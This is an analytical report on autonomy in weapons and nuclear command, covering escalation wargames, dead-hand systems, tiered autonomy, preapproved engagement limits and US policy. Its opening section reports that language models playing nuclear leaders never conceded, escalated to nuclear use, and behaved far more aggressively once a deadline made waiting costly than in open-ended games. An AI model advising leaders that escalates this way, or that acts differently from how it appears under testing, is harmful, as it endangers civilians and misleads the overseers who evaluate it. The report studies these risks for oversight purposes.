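In a newer experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended.

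Twelve of the games had a deadline, a turn after which the result was final. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once.

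The deadlines limited the number of turns rather than the time the models had to think, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when machines have to decide in seconds. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate. The games do suggest that a system can look restrained in one setting and behave very differently when waiting means losing. A military that tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have misjudged how it behaves under a deadline.

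Payne also cites an earlier experiment in which language models behaved significantly more aggressively than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Newer models may behave better or worse. Software that controls a drone also differs from a language model playing a president, so these results bear more on AI advice to leaders than on automatic weapons.

### Nuclear launch

The competitive argument is most extreme for nuclear weapons. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half that. Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that stealthy and hypersonic weapons could leave a president too little warning time to recognize an attack and order a response. They proposed that the United States consider an AI system with responses decided in advance. They reasoned that an enemy who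 knew retaliation was certain would have no reason to try a surprise attack on the country's leaders.

The name comes from a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to published accounts, once leaders activated it in a crisis, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, it passed launch authority to a few officers in a protected bunker, so by these accounts even Perimeter left the last step to people.

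The main answer to Lowther and McGiffin is that a country has to retaliate quickly only if the attack can destroy its means of retaliating. A missile in a known silo may be lost unless it launches before the enemy's warheads land, but a submarine hidden at sea can still fire the next day. A country with enough submarines can therefore wait until it knows whether an attack was real, who launched it and what response makes sense.

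Killing a country's leaders creates a problem of authority and communication, which a faster decision would not necessarily solve. British prime ministers deal with it by writing sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The letters record an earlier human decision, and a human officer reads them.

Russia's Status-6 nuclear drone needs some autonomy because radio works badly underwater, rather than for speed. A RAND paper on AI and nuclear war describes it as crossing the ocean by itself to strike the US coast after an American first strike. A 6,000 km journey would take two and a half days at the 100 km per hour the paper mentions.

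The other answer is that warning systems have been wrong. In November 1979, US computers showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, Soviet satellites detected sunlight reflecting off clouds and reported it as five American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. In 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and the alert reached President Yeltsin.

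In the decision model, an alarm in these cases has a tiny chance of being real, and launching on a false one would do enormous harm. Hidden submarines also make waiting less dangerous. Under those conditions, automatic launch on warning would be justified only if the machine were extraordinarily reliable. A system that waits for actual nuclear explosions, as Perimeter reportedly does, would not have responded to any of the three false alarms, but its sensors could fail in other ways.

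AI could weaken the first answer by making hidden forces easier to find. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried that AI analysis of sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable. Those countries might react even if the belief was false. Quieter submarines or more widely scattered launchers would still be a better remedy than automatic launch, because they restore time for a decision instead of accepting its loss.

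The United States has the most explicit policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement includes a way to verify compliance.

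Russia joined neither statement, and its commanders have said that Perimeter remains in service. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* reports that Russia told the UN in 2023 that it wasn't overly concerned about keeping total direct human control over autonomous weapons in general. Russia has promised less than the other two, but that doesn't mean it would let a machine start a nuclear war.

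### Why restraint can fail when both sides want it

Two governments can both remove people from their decisions even when both would prefer to keep them. Each cell in the table gives side A's payoff, then side B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B keeps people | B removes people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps people | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A removes people | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will keep people, A does best by keeping them too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If A is sure that B will remove them, A does best by following, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is stable for both sides to keep people and also for both to remove them, and fear alone can lead them to the second, worse outcome.

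Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B keeps people. Keeping people gives A an average payoff of 4q, and removing them gives 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Keeping people is therefore better only if q is above two-thirds. A government that thinks the other side will probably keep its people, but puts the chance below two-thirds, would still remove its own.

A can make being slower less disastrous without B's cooperation. It might scatter its aircraft, buy more interceptors or build spare communication links. If that raises A's payoff for being the slower side from 0 to 1, q only has to exceed one-half. If the payoff is 2 or more, A has no reason to follow B.

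Some safety measures help even if the other side doesn't adopt them. Experts who played a tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that Washington should take the lead on rules to keep US and Chinese uncrewed vehicles from colliding, even without China's agreement (Breaking Defense, 2024).

The game changes if speed is so valuable that each side's best outcome is to be the only one without people. With 5s in place of the 3s, each side does better by removing its people whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust is no longer enough. An agreement would need penalties or some other way to make cheating unprofitable. Claims that the faster side always wins therefore do harm, because a government that believes them will think it is in the second game even if it is in the first.

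### Checking what the other side has done

The Lowy Institute article recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which autonomous American ships enforce the blockade during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. If the ships were set to fire automatically at any Soviet vessel that crossed the line, the Soviets would have to choose between war and peace. But the Americans would have to convince them that the ships really were autonomous, and the Soviets might think it was a bluff.

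A promise to keep people in control is just as hard to prove. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a crew can switch between the two modes. Inspecting the software would expose military secrets, and the owner could install another version afterward.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. A military would keep a sealed record of each engagement, including the human order to fire, and deposit a short code computed from that record. If investigators later demanded the record, they could check it against the code, which would not match if the record had been altered. The military could then show that someone ordered a particular shot without revealing every other shot. The scheme would not show that the person had time to think, and a state could leave some weapons out of it.

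AI that advises commanders is even harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It warns that two countries could sign an arms control agreement and then each rely on its own model to guide its decisions. Limits on where weapons operate or how many a country deploys would be easier to monitor, since satellites and inspectors can see some of that.

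Diplomats have not yet agreed to negotiate any binding rules. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty 128 countries have ratified, held its review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument.

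The convention works by consensus, so one country can stop an agreement. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also accused the United States of opposing stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

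## Does tiered autonomy solve the problem?

Tiered autonomy sets levels for how much a machine may do without human approval and switches between them according to the situation or the stakes. For example, a base could require human approval for every shot on ordinary days and let its weapons fire automatically only during a raid too large for the crew to handle. Crews already do a simple version when they switch Patriot or Aegis between modes. Newer designs add more levels, and some let software choose among them.

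### Levels and stages

Many of these designs build on the ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan published with William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, narrows them down, and then suggests one. At level 5 it acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the person learns less afterward at each higher level. At level 10 the computer decides everything without involving the person.

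That scale treats a decision as a single task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A missile defense system could detect and classify every object automatically, wait for a person to decide whether to fire, and then aim and launch by itself.

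van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, apply this idea to a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Their software observes and interprets the scene automatically and ranks possible actions. It needs a person's approval for anything dangerous or escalatory, but can carry out routine maneuvers alone. Two naval experts had tried one version with little automation throughout and another with much more, and neither version was best in every situation. Two other experts then favored the mixed design. Four opinions about a concept are thin evidence, but the design is sensible.

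It still leaves the person dependent on the first two stages, where a misclassification misled the crew that shot down the Tornado.

### What changes the level?

The simplest method is to let the operator switch between tiers. But de Greef and Arciszewski point out in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that an overloaded operator would probably neglect this extra task.

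A fixed rule avoids that problem. It might be based on the number of threats or the time left, which on a ship is usually judged by distance. The computer could step in when a missile comes within a set range and the crew has not engaged it. *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System Driven by Real-Time Assessment* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2005) cites an earlier system that used the projected time until impact.

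In a third method, adaptive automation, the machine estimates when the operator needs help. In de Greef and Arciszewski's design, the crew and the computer each identify every track separately. The computer treats growing disagreement and slow reactions as signs that the crew is falling behind. It also counts tracks, giving more weight to unknown, suspect and hostile ones. Other researchers have used body signals. *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (Wilson and Russell, 2007) found that people performed better with help triggered by these signals than with no help. But de Greef and Arciszewski warn that the body reacts late, and that people under strain may still be doing well.

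Disagreement between a crew and its computer is also a risky signal for giving the computer more authority. On the Vincennes, it would have correctly suggested that the crew was in trouble. But in 2003, Alpha Battery's officers disagreed with their computer because it had labeled a Navy jet as a missile, and giving the computer more authority at that moment could have killed a second pilot.

### Does switching help?

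Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had 16 young adults supervise a simulated drone and ground robot during five-minute missions while answering radio calls and watching a map for icons that moved. In some missions, software could take over identifying the drone's targets halfway through. The fixed version always did, while the adaptive version did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

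| | No software | Fixed | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Average workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automation clearly helped, but it is unclear whether adapting it helped further. The software stayed off in only four of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, people received the same help at the same point as in the fixed version, so something else may explain most of the difference between the two versions. The software also stayed on for the rest of the mission once it was activated, and it identified targets but did not decide whether to fire.

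A more realistic naval test was also encouraging. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports that eight naval officers in a simulated command center were 60 percent more efficient with adaptive automation, and 65 percent more efficient in the more complicated scenarios. The researchers found no negative side effects. In what appears to be the same test, de Greef and Arciszewski report no difference in the officers' trust or in how hard they felt they were working. But eight officers are too few to reveal a rare wrongful engagement, and efficiency is a poor guide to how often one would happen.

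### Golden Dome's dial

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, wants to let its operators choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". In August he said operators would want more automation as a fight became more dynamic, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). In September he said control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, call this a slider and ask who moves it.

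Emil Michael would allow more autonomy where a mistake would do less harm. Guetlein's dial instead increases autonomy as the attack gets faster. These principles can conflict, as in a fast raid over a city with airliners nearby, where the speed favors more autonomy but the possible harm favors less. Some people would do without the lower settings altogether. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, thinks the system must make decisions without human input.

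*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), his April testimony to the Senate, says that Congress had provided about $22.9 billion and that a coalition of companies was building the command system. It doesn't mention levels of automation. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Further tests depended on funding for fiscal 2027.

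The autonomy dial is still a plan, and the Pentagon has not published the system's overall design. Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contract awards for the rule connecting sensors to weapons, or a test of that rule, and found neither. They work in the industry that would get such work, but they are right that a system with adjustable autonomy needs a rule for when to change the level.

The Army planned to first define what human operators do at every terminal and launching station, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). That would show which stages people still handle and which of those they would lose at a higher autonomy setting.

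### A raid in three tiers

Suppose a base has two reviewers, who each need 15 seconds to check an object. For each group of objects, a computer compares the time needed to review them all with the time available. If reviewing would take up to 75 percent of that time, a reviewer must approve every shot. From 75 to 100 percent, the computer fires at the last useful moment unless a reviewer vetoes the shot. Above 100 percent, it fires without waiting. The 75 percent threshold follows a guideline, cited by de Greef and Arciszewski, that people should be busy for no more than 70 to 80 percent of the time available.

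| Minute | New objects | Review needed | Time available | Tier for that group | Who is told of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 drones | 30 s | 240 s | Approval | No change |
| 3 | 30 slow objects | 225 s | 240 s | Veto | Crew and air traffic controllers |
| 5 | 6 missiles | 45 s | 30 s | Automatic | Crew, controllers, nearby batteries and base commander |
| 8 | None | None | None | Approval | Everyone told earlier |

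Controllers need to know so they can keep friendly aircraft away from the base. The computer also has to apply the tiers to each group separately. By minute 5 the reviewers have checked 16 of the 30 slow objects. If the base had a single switch for everything, turning on automatic fire against the six missiles would also expose the 14 objects that no one had checked yet.

### Knowing which mode is active

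Whenever the tier changes, someone may misunderstand what the weapon will do next, as happened in 2003 to the director who ordered Patriot launchers to ready. Van Tuijn and colleagues list this mode confusion as a drawback of their own design. They propose displaying the mode clearly, showing how much time is left for a veto, and locking critical tasks so that nobody can automate them during a mission.

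In the drone experiment, the computer announced the change by sound and text. One such announcement in five minutes is easy to follow, but a crew in a raid already has many alarms to deal with. On the Gettysburg, people missed or ignored radio calls to stop shooting. Fewer tiers would help, and so would a short delay before the system returns to a lower tier, to keep it from switching back and forth.

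### Confusion and decoys

Suppose 20 of the 30 slow objects in the example raid are attack drones and the other ten are friendly drones whose IFF isn't responding. Reviewing the attack drones alone would take 150 seconds, or 63 percent of the time available, so the base would have stayed in the approval tier. The friendly drones move it into the veto tier, where the computer will fire at whatever it flags unless someone objects.

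This is a basic flaw in triggers based on workload, which measure how late people will be. In the decision model, the choice between approval and a veto depends on the mix of objects and the computer's accuracy. Suppose the computer flags 98 percent of the attack drones and 2 percent of the friendly ones. A veto is then better unless a wrongful engagement is more than 98 times as bad as a miss. If the silent IFF makes the computer flag half of the friendly drones, that threshold falls to about 4.

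Holding fire when the situation is unclear can also be deadly. In January 2024, an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that the drone arrived while a friendly one was returning, and that nobody fired an interceptor.

A better approach is to give the computer the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. De Greef and Arciszewski's design allows this because it can move individual tracks between the person and the machine. If the computer handled the 20 objects that behaved only like attack drones, the reviewers could check the other ten in 75 seconds, less than a third of the time available. But this works only if the computer recognizes which cases are doubtful, and a doubtful case can look clear, as the Tornado's symbol did to the Patriot crew in 2003.

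An enemy who learns the rule can trigger it on purpose. Two reviewers can check 24 objects within 75 percent of the 240 seconds, so 25 cheap decoys are enough to move the base to the veto tier. With a third reviewer, the enemy would need 37. The enemy might do this to make the base waste interceptors or shoot down an airliner.

Gopalaswamy and Dant propose writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn civilians automatically within seconds of a radar detection. This preparation is worth copying, but a false launch could kill people rather than send them to a shelter, as a false warning does. Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, offer more direct protection by letting users set the lowest and highest permitted levels of automation beforehand. A base near an airline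 route could rule out automatic fire against slow objects, however many decoys arrived.

### When the highest tier becomes normal

Once the software can handle a raid, officials have a reason to cut the crew. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said increased autonomy would reduce staffing and therefore costs, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes Dan Wald, an AI director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who said moving people from in the loop to on the loop could reduce the number needed from a dozen to two.

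If all 12 crew members at the example base were reviewers, they could approve shots at up to 144 slow objects before the base moved to the veto tier. With two reviewers, the limit is 24. A raid of 50 drones would therefore need a higher tier only because the base had cut its staff. Under the same rule, the base would rely on automatic fire more often, and the remaining crew would get less practice at deciding whether to fire.

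De Greef and Arciszewski say adaptive automation should scale back when activity drops. That works only if enough trained people remain to take the work back. A military could set a minimum crew size for the approval tier and make each period of automatic fire expire unless a commander renews it. It could also record how many hours a unit spends in each tier to check whether an emergency setting has become routine.

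### The trouble with a single scale

Critics also object to ranking autonomy by level. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports several criticisms that the engineer David Kaber discusses, including that levels don't specify who is responsible for the outcome. If an operator selects "full automation" and the weapon hits an airliner, that setting doesn't determine whether the operator, the commander or the designer is to blame.

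The labels can also hide what happens when nobody answers. van Tuijn and colleagues classify their level 4 as "in the loop", although the person really has only a veto, because the software carries out its own proposal if they don't choose in time. Their interface even displays this mode as "human-approved". A commander who saw only those labels could wrongly believe that silence would prevent a shot.

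A higher level of autonomy isn't always more dangerous. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, includes a table matching levels of autonomy to the human's role and the operational risk. The table may help with training, but the risk also depends on the target and the setting. An automatic gun firing at missiles over empty ocean may endanger fewer civilians than strikes on a list of buildings when a person spends 45 seconds approving each one.

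Choosing the right level also requires evidence about how people will perform at it. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 criticism that methods for dividing work between people and machines assumed that large amounts of performance data existed for the conditions of each new design. Companies are still building prototypes of Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors, so no crew has used them in a raid. Even with good data, a level would specify only how freely the machine may act. People would still have to decide what it may fire at, where and for how long.

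## Can people approve the limits in advance instead of each action?

A preauthorized action envelope is a set of limits that people approve before a weapon needs to fire. The weapon may act alone inside the limits, but needs a person's approval to act outside them. People set the limits hours or days before an attack, so they don't have to make the decision in the seconds between detection and impact.

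### Writing an envelope

The captain of the illustrative warship, expecting low-flying missiles from one stretch of coast, might approve these limits:

| Limit | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| Target | Closing on the ship at more than 250 m/s, less than 50 m above the water |
| Area | Within 25 km, on the side facing the coast |
| Duration | 30 minutes |
| Shots | Four, then ask for more |
| Ends early if | IFF or the data link fails, or a friendly aircraft enters the area |

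Before each shot, the computer checks the track against every preapproved limit. If the track fails any check, the weapon holds fire and alerts the crew. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, 5 meters above the water, passes. A cruising airliner fails on altitude. A propeller drone fails on speed, so the crew has to decide whether to fire at it. When the 30 minutes run out, the weapon again needs approval for each shot.

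Whoever signs off on the limits should be able to judge the harm from both missing a real missile and firing at the wrong aircraft. A captain knows what a missile would do to the ship, but may not know which aircraft are due to pass. If the area covered by the limits touches an air route, the regional air-defense commander should sign too. Before signing, they could run the past week's radar recordings through the settings and review everything the ship would have fired at.

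Limits on time and number of shots are more dependable than limits on target type or area because they still work when the radar is wrong. A limit on target type applies to the track on the screen, which may not match the real object. The Patriot battery that shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18 was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. An area limit would have failed on the vehicle that shot down Flight 752 because the vehicle was misaligned.

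### Aegis doctrine statements

The Navy's Aegis ships have used a version of this design for decades. The Navy developed Aegis in response to more dangerous anti-ship missiles and first deployed it in 1983. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, explains that radar-directed weapons had already required computers to do the calculations, so crews could not run an engagement by hand.

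Crews control the automation through doctrine statements, preset rules for how the ship's combat system responds to a track. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, describes people manually entering doctrine to adjust and select a combat system's automatic reactions. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes Aegis crews writing these statements using features such as a track's speed, altitude, heading and IFF reply. Crews also choose how much the computer may do when a track matches. At the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the ship fires at a matching track unless someone stops it.

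A ship can therefore apply different rules to different threats at the same time. One statement might allow automatic fire at fast, low objects, while another requires approval to fire at high, slow ones.

Statements that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, one might label as hostile any approaching aircraft that doesn't answer an IFF query, and another might tell the system to fire at anything labeled hostile within 25 km. Together they would make the system fire at a friendly jet with a broken IFF, even though the officers who wrote them didn't intend that. Crews therefore need to test all the active statements together, and repeat the test whenever they add one.

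### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons must complete engagements within a time, area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get more input from the operator. These constraints form an envelope, though the directive sets no maximum time, area or number of shots.

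The directive also distinguishes between choosing specific targets and choosing a type of target. A weapon that attacks only a particular formation of tanks chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead approves a model of tank, the weapon is autonomous, even if the operator also set the area and the time.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Weapons for local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if they protect bases or vehicles with people in them, target equipment rather than people, and have an operator who can intervene. A separate exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles.

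So speed and volume exempt a defensive weapon from the senior review, but it must still meet the requirements for testing, limits on time and area, and human judgment. The exemption probably would not cover Michael's interceptor in orbit, since protecting a whole country is hard to describe as local defense.

The exemption requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, but it exists for attacks in which people may be too slow to do that. Against a missile seconds away, the condition may hold only if something other than the operator limits the damage.

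The senior review may not be much of an obstacle. As of 2019, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through it, according to Breaking Defense. The deputy defense secretary can also waive it when the military need is urgent.

These rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September and no new text has been widely reported, so the 2023 version still appears to be in force.

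### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter rules in 2021, which have influenced the UN talks. The rules would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. They would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and restrict how long the weapons operate, over what area and on what scale. They would also allow these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and require a person who can supervise them and switch them off in time.

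Under these rules, an autonomous weapon could not attack a warehouse, which becomes a military target only through what people do with it. An anti-ship missile is military by nature, so the ship's envelope would probably comply over empty ocean. Airliners and merchant ships would make compliance harder in the Persian Gulf.

People can set limits on a weapon in advance and still leave most of the choice to the machine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes ten autonomous drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The drones' maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". By that account, people chose the place but not the kind of target, so anyone who walked into the field was at risk. The Red Cross's rules would forbid this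 use.

### Is it still human control?

In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), an Air Force lawyer, asks whether a weapon that nobody can recall could still be under meaningful human control if a person set narrow enough limits beforehand. Cook objects to definitions that require complete awareness of the target area and a way to abort every attack. People have never had that kind of control in war, since nobody can call back even a thrown rock.

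He proposes judging a weapon on three things: how long it can go between leaving human control and striking, how large an area it can strike in and who is there, and how well it distinguishes targets before attacking. A guided air-to-air missile chases its target for a few minutes at most. Israel's Harpy can search for radars for two and a half hours. The Pentagon's research agency was planning an uncrewed vessel that could reportedly hunt submarines for 90 days without human contact. A land mine does badly because it has no time limit and explodes under whoever sets it off.

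Cook would score the three together, so a weapon that does poorly on one has to do well on the others. A developer could then justify a 90-day mission by promising excellent discrimination. A separate time limit would be safer, because discrimination is the hardest of the three to measure and the easiest for an enemy to undermine.

He also warns against relying on the distinction between attack and defense. A system that detects a missile launch might fire at the launcher in another country instead of at the missile. People can settle this by stating in the envelope what the weapon may hit. "Incoming missiles" excludes the launcher, but "threats to the ship" might include it.

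### What a limit on shots buys

If a weapon fires every 5 seconds and its supervisor needs 60 seconds to recognize an error and stop it, it can make 12 wrongful shots. With a cap of four, it can make four. In general, the most it can do is the smaller of the cap and

time to stop the weapon ÷ time between shots

The cap limits wrongful shots whatever caused the error. With a cap of four, an automatic Patriot battery could have fired at no more than four of the 15 missiles that appeared on Echo Battery's screens in 2003. But ten ships, each with a cap of four, can still fire 40 wrongful shots if they share a software fault, so the fleet needs a cap too.

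But four shots are far too few in a real saturation attack. If 20 missiles attack, one needs a shot every 5 seconds, and every shot hits, a ship that stops after four shots leaves 16 missiles for other defenses. It could ask permission for four more shots, and the table assumes an answer takes 15 seconds.

| Rule | Missiles not fired at in a real raid | Wrongful shots at false tracks in the first 60 seconds |
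| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 0 | 12 |
| Four shots, no renewal | 16 | 4 |
| Four shots, asks after the fourth | 6 | 4 if refused, 8 if approved |
| Four shots, asks after the second | 0 | 4 if refused, 12 if approved |

Asking for renewal early removes the gap in the defense, but the supervisor has only 15 seconds to answer and needs 60 to recognize an error. They may approve one renewal after another while the ship fires at nothing, or at friendly forces. Renewal is a real check only if the crew has to judge something easier than whether the whole picture is wrong. For example, they could check whether the first interceptor hit anything, or whether another ship detects the same missiles.

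Without renewals, the right choice depends on how likely the raid is to be real. Call that chance R. The cap prevents eight wrongful shots if the tracks are false and lets 16 more missiles through if they are real. With W and M again standing for the harm of a wrongful engagement and a miss, the cap lowers the expected loss when

(1 − R)·8·W > R·16·M

If R is 50 percent, a wrongful engagement has to be more than twice as bad as a miss, and if R is 90 percent, more than 18 times as bad. A base that has just received warning of a large launch should therefore have a higher cap than it would on an ordinary day, and someone should sign for the change.

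### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force has good evidence that an envelope can work when no weapon is involved. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which it began fitting to F-16s in 2014, compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn and the jet fell into a supersonic dive. His instructor was still shouting at him to recover when the system pulled the jet out. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

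The rule on false activations is as important as the saves. The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system therefore waits until after a pilot would normally have pulled up. A needless climb could expose a low-flying jet to enemy radar, and pilots who experienced many of them would switch the system off. The designers accepted that waiting this long means the system can't prevent every crash.

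Here people approved one trigger and one action, which lasts a few seconds and is usually harmless even when it is unnecessary. The computer also doesn't have to deal with an opponent trying to fool it, because its only hazard is terrain. The save record is strong evidence for acting automatically under those conditions, but an automatic gun has only the short deadline in common with this system.

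### Cutting off a computer

Cyber defense has deadlines just as short. In *Wired*, Andy Greenberg (2018) reported that in 2017 the NotPetya malware brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. An analyst who needed a minute to approve a response would have been too late.

Many companies let security software isolate a suspicious computer automatically. The software blocks the computer's ordinary network traffic but keeps a connection to the security team, who can restore access if the alarm was false. If it wrongly isolates 100 office computers for 20 minutes each, the company loses about 33 hours of computer time. That is annoying, but W is small enough that it makes sense to act first and review later.

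Some isolations are harder to undo. A hospital may need the connection between a patient monitor and the nurses' station during those 20 minutes. A mistaken isolation that takes minutes to reverse on one machine can also take days to reverse across an organization. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a similar problem in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

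Sensible limits would keep the software from isolating medical equipment on its own and cap how many other computers it can isolate without a person's approval. An attacker who knows the rules could still imitate an infection to make the software disconnect a company's computers. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so the Pentagon needs other rules for its own cyber defenses.

### When the picture is out of date

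The captain approves an envelope based on what the crew believes is in the area at that moment. People on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. If the captain had approved automatic fire based on that belief, the envelope would have contained the same mistake, and the ship could have fired without anyone repeating it.

Even a correct picture of the area becomes outdated. If friendly aircraft enter the area at random, once every four hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/4), or about 12 percent for a 30-minute envelope and 78 percent for a six-hour one. An aircraft that arrives isn't necessarily in danger, since it may fail the target check, but over six hours the captain is relying almost entirely on that check to keep friendly aircraft safe.

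Short envelopes need frequent renewal, and people who renew one every half hour may stop reading it. Expiry conditions help because they end an envelope when a specified event occurs, not after a set time. But they fail if the event goes undetected. The sailors on the Gettysburg did not know their IFF was faulty, and a computer that had not detected the fault either would not have ended the envelope.

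### Why envelopes widen

When a missile gets through because it was slightly too slow or too high for the settings, commanders have an obvious reason to loosen them. They don't notice the friendly aircraft that narrow settings protect. If a unit lowers its 250-meter-per-second threshold by 10 percent five times, each change looks small, but the threshold ends up at 148 meters per second, which many friendly jets exceed.

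The directive deals with part of this problem. A weapon that went through senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, targets, setting or the expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Comparing the weapon with the one originally approved, rather than with its latest version, stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. But that protection doesn't cover local defenses that never needed the review, and a crew can change its doctrine statements without altering the weapon.

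Limits are easiest to widen when they exist only as rules. Just Security points out that some weapons capable of acting fully autonomously are semi-autonomous in practice only because doctrine and policy require it. One order could lift that requirement without any new engineering or testing.

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The directive requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". That is the right standard, but testers can try only the countermeasures they think of, not ones an enemy invents ten years later. This limit applies even to a program like the one for Aegis, which was unusually thorough for its time. Young reports that engineers assembled nearly all of the system's parts at a site on land, simulating the missiles and launchers, and proved the concept with live firings at sea.

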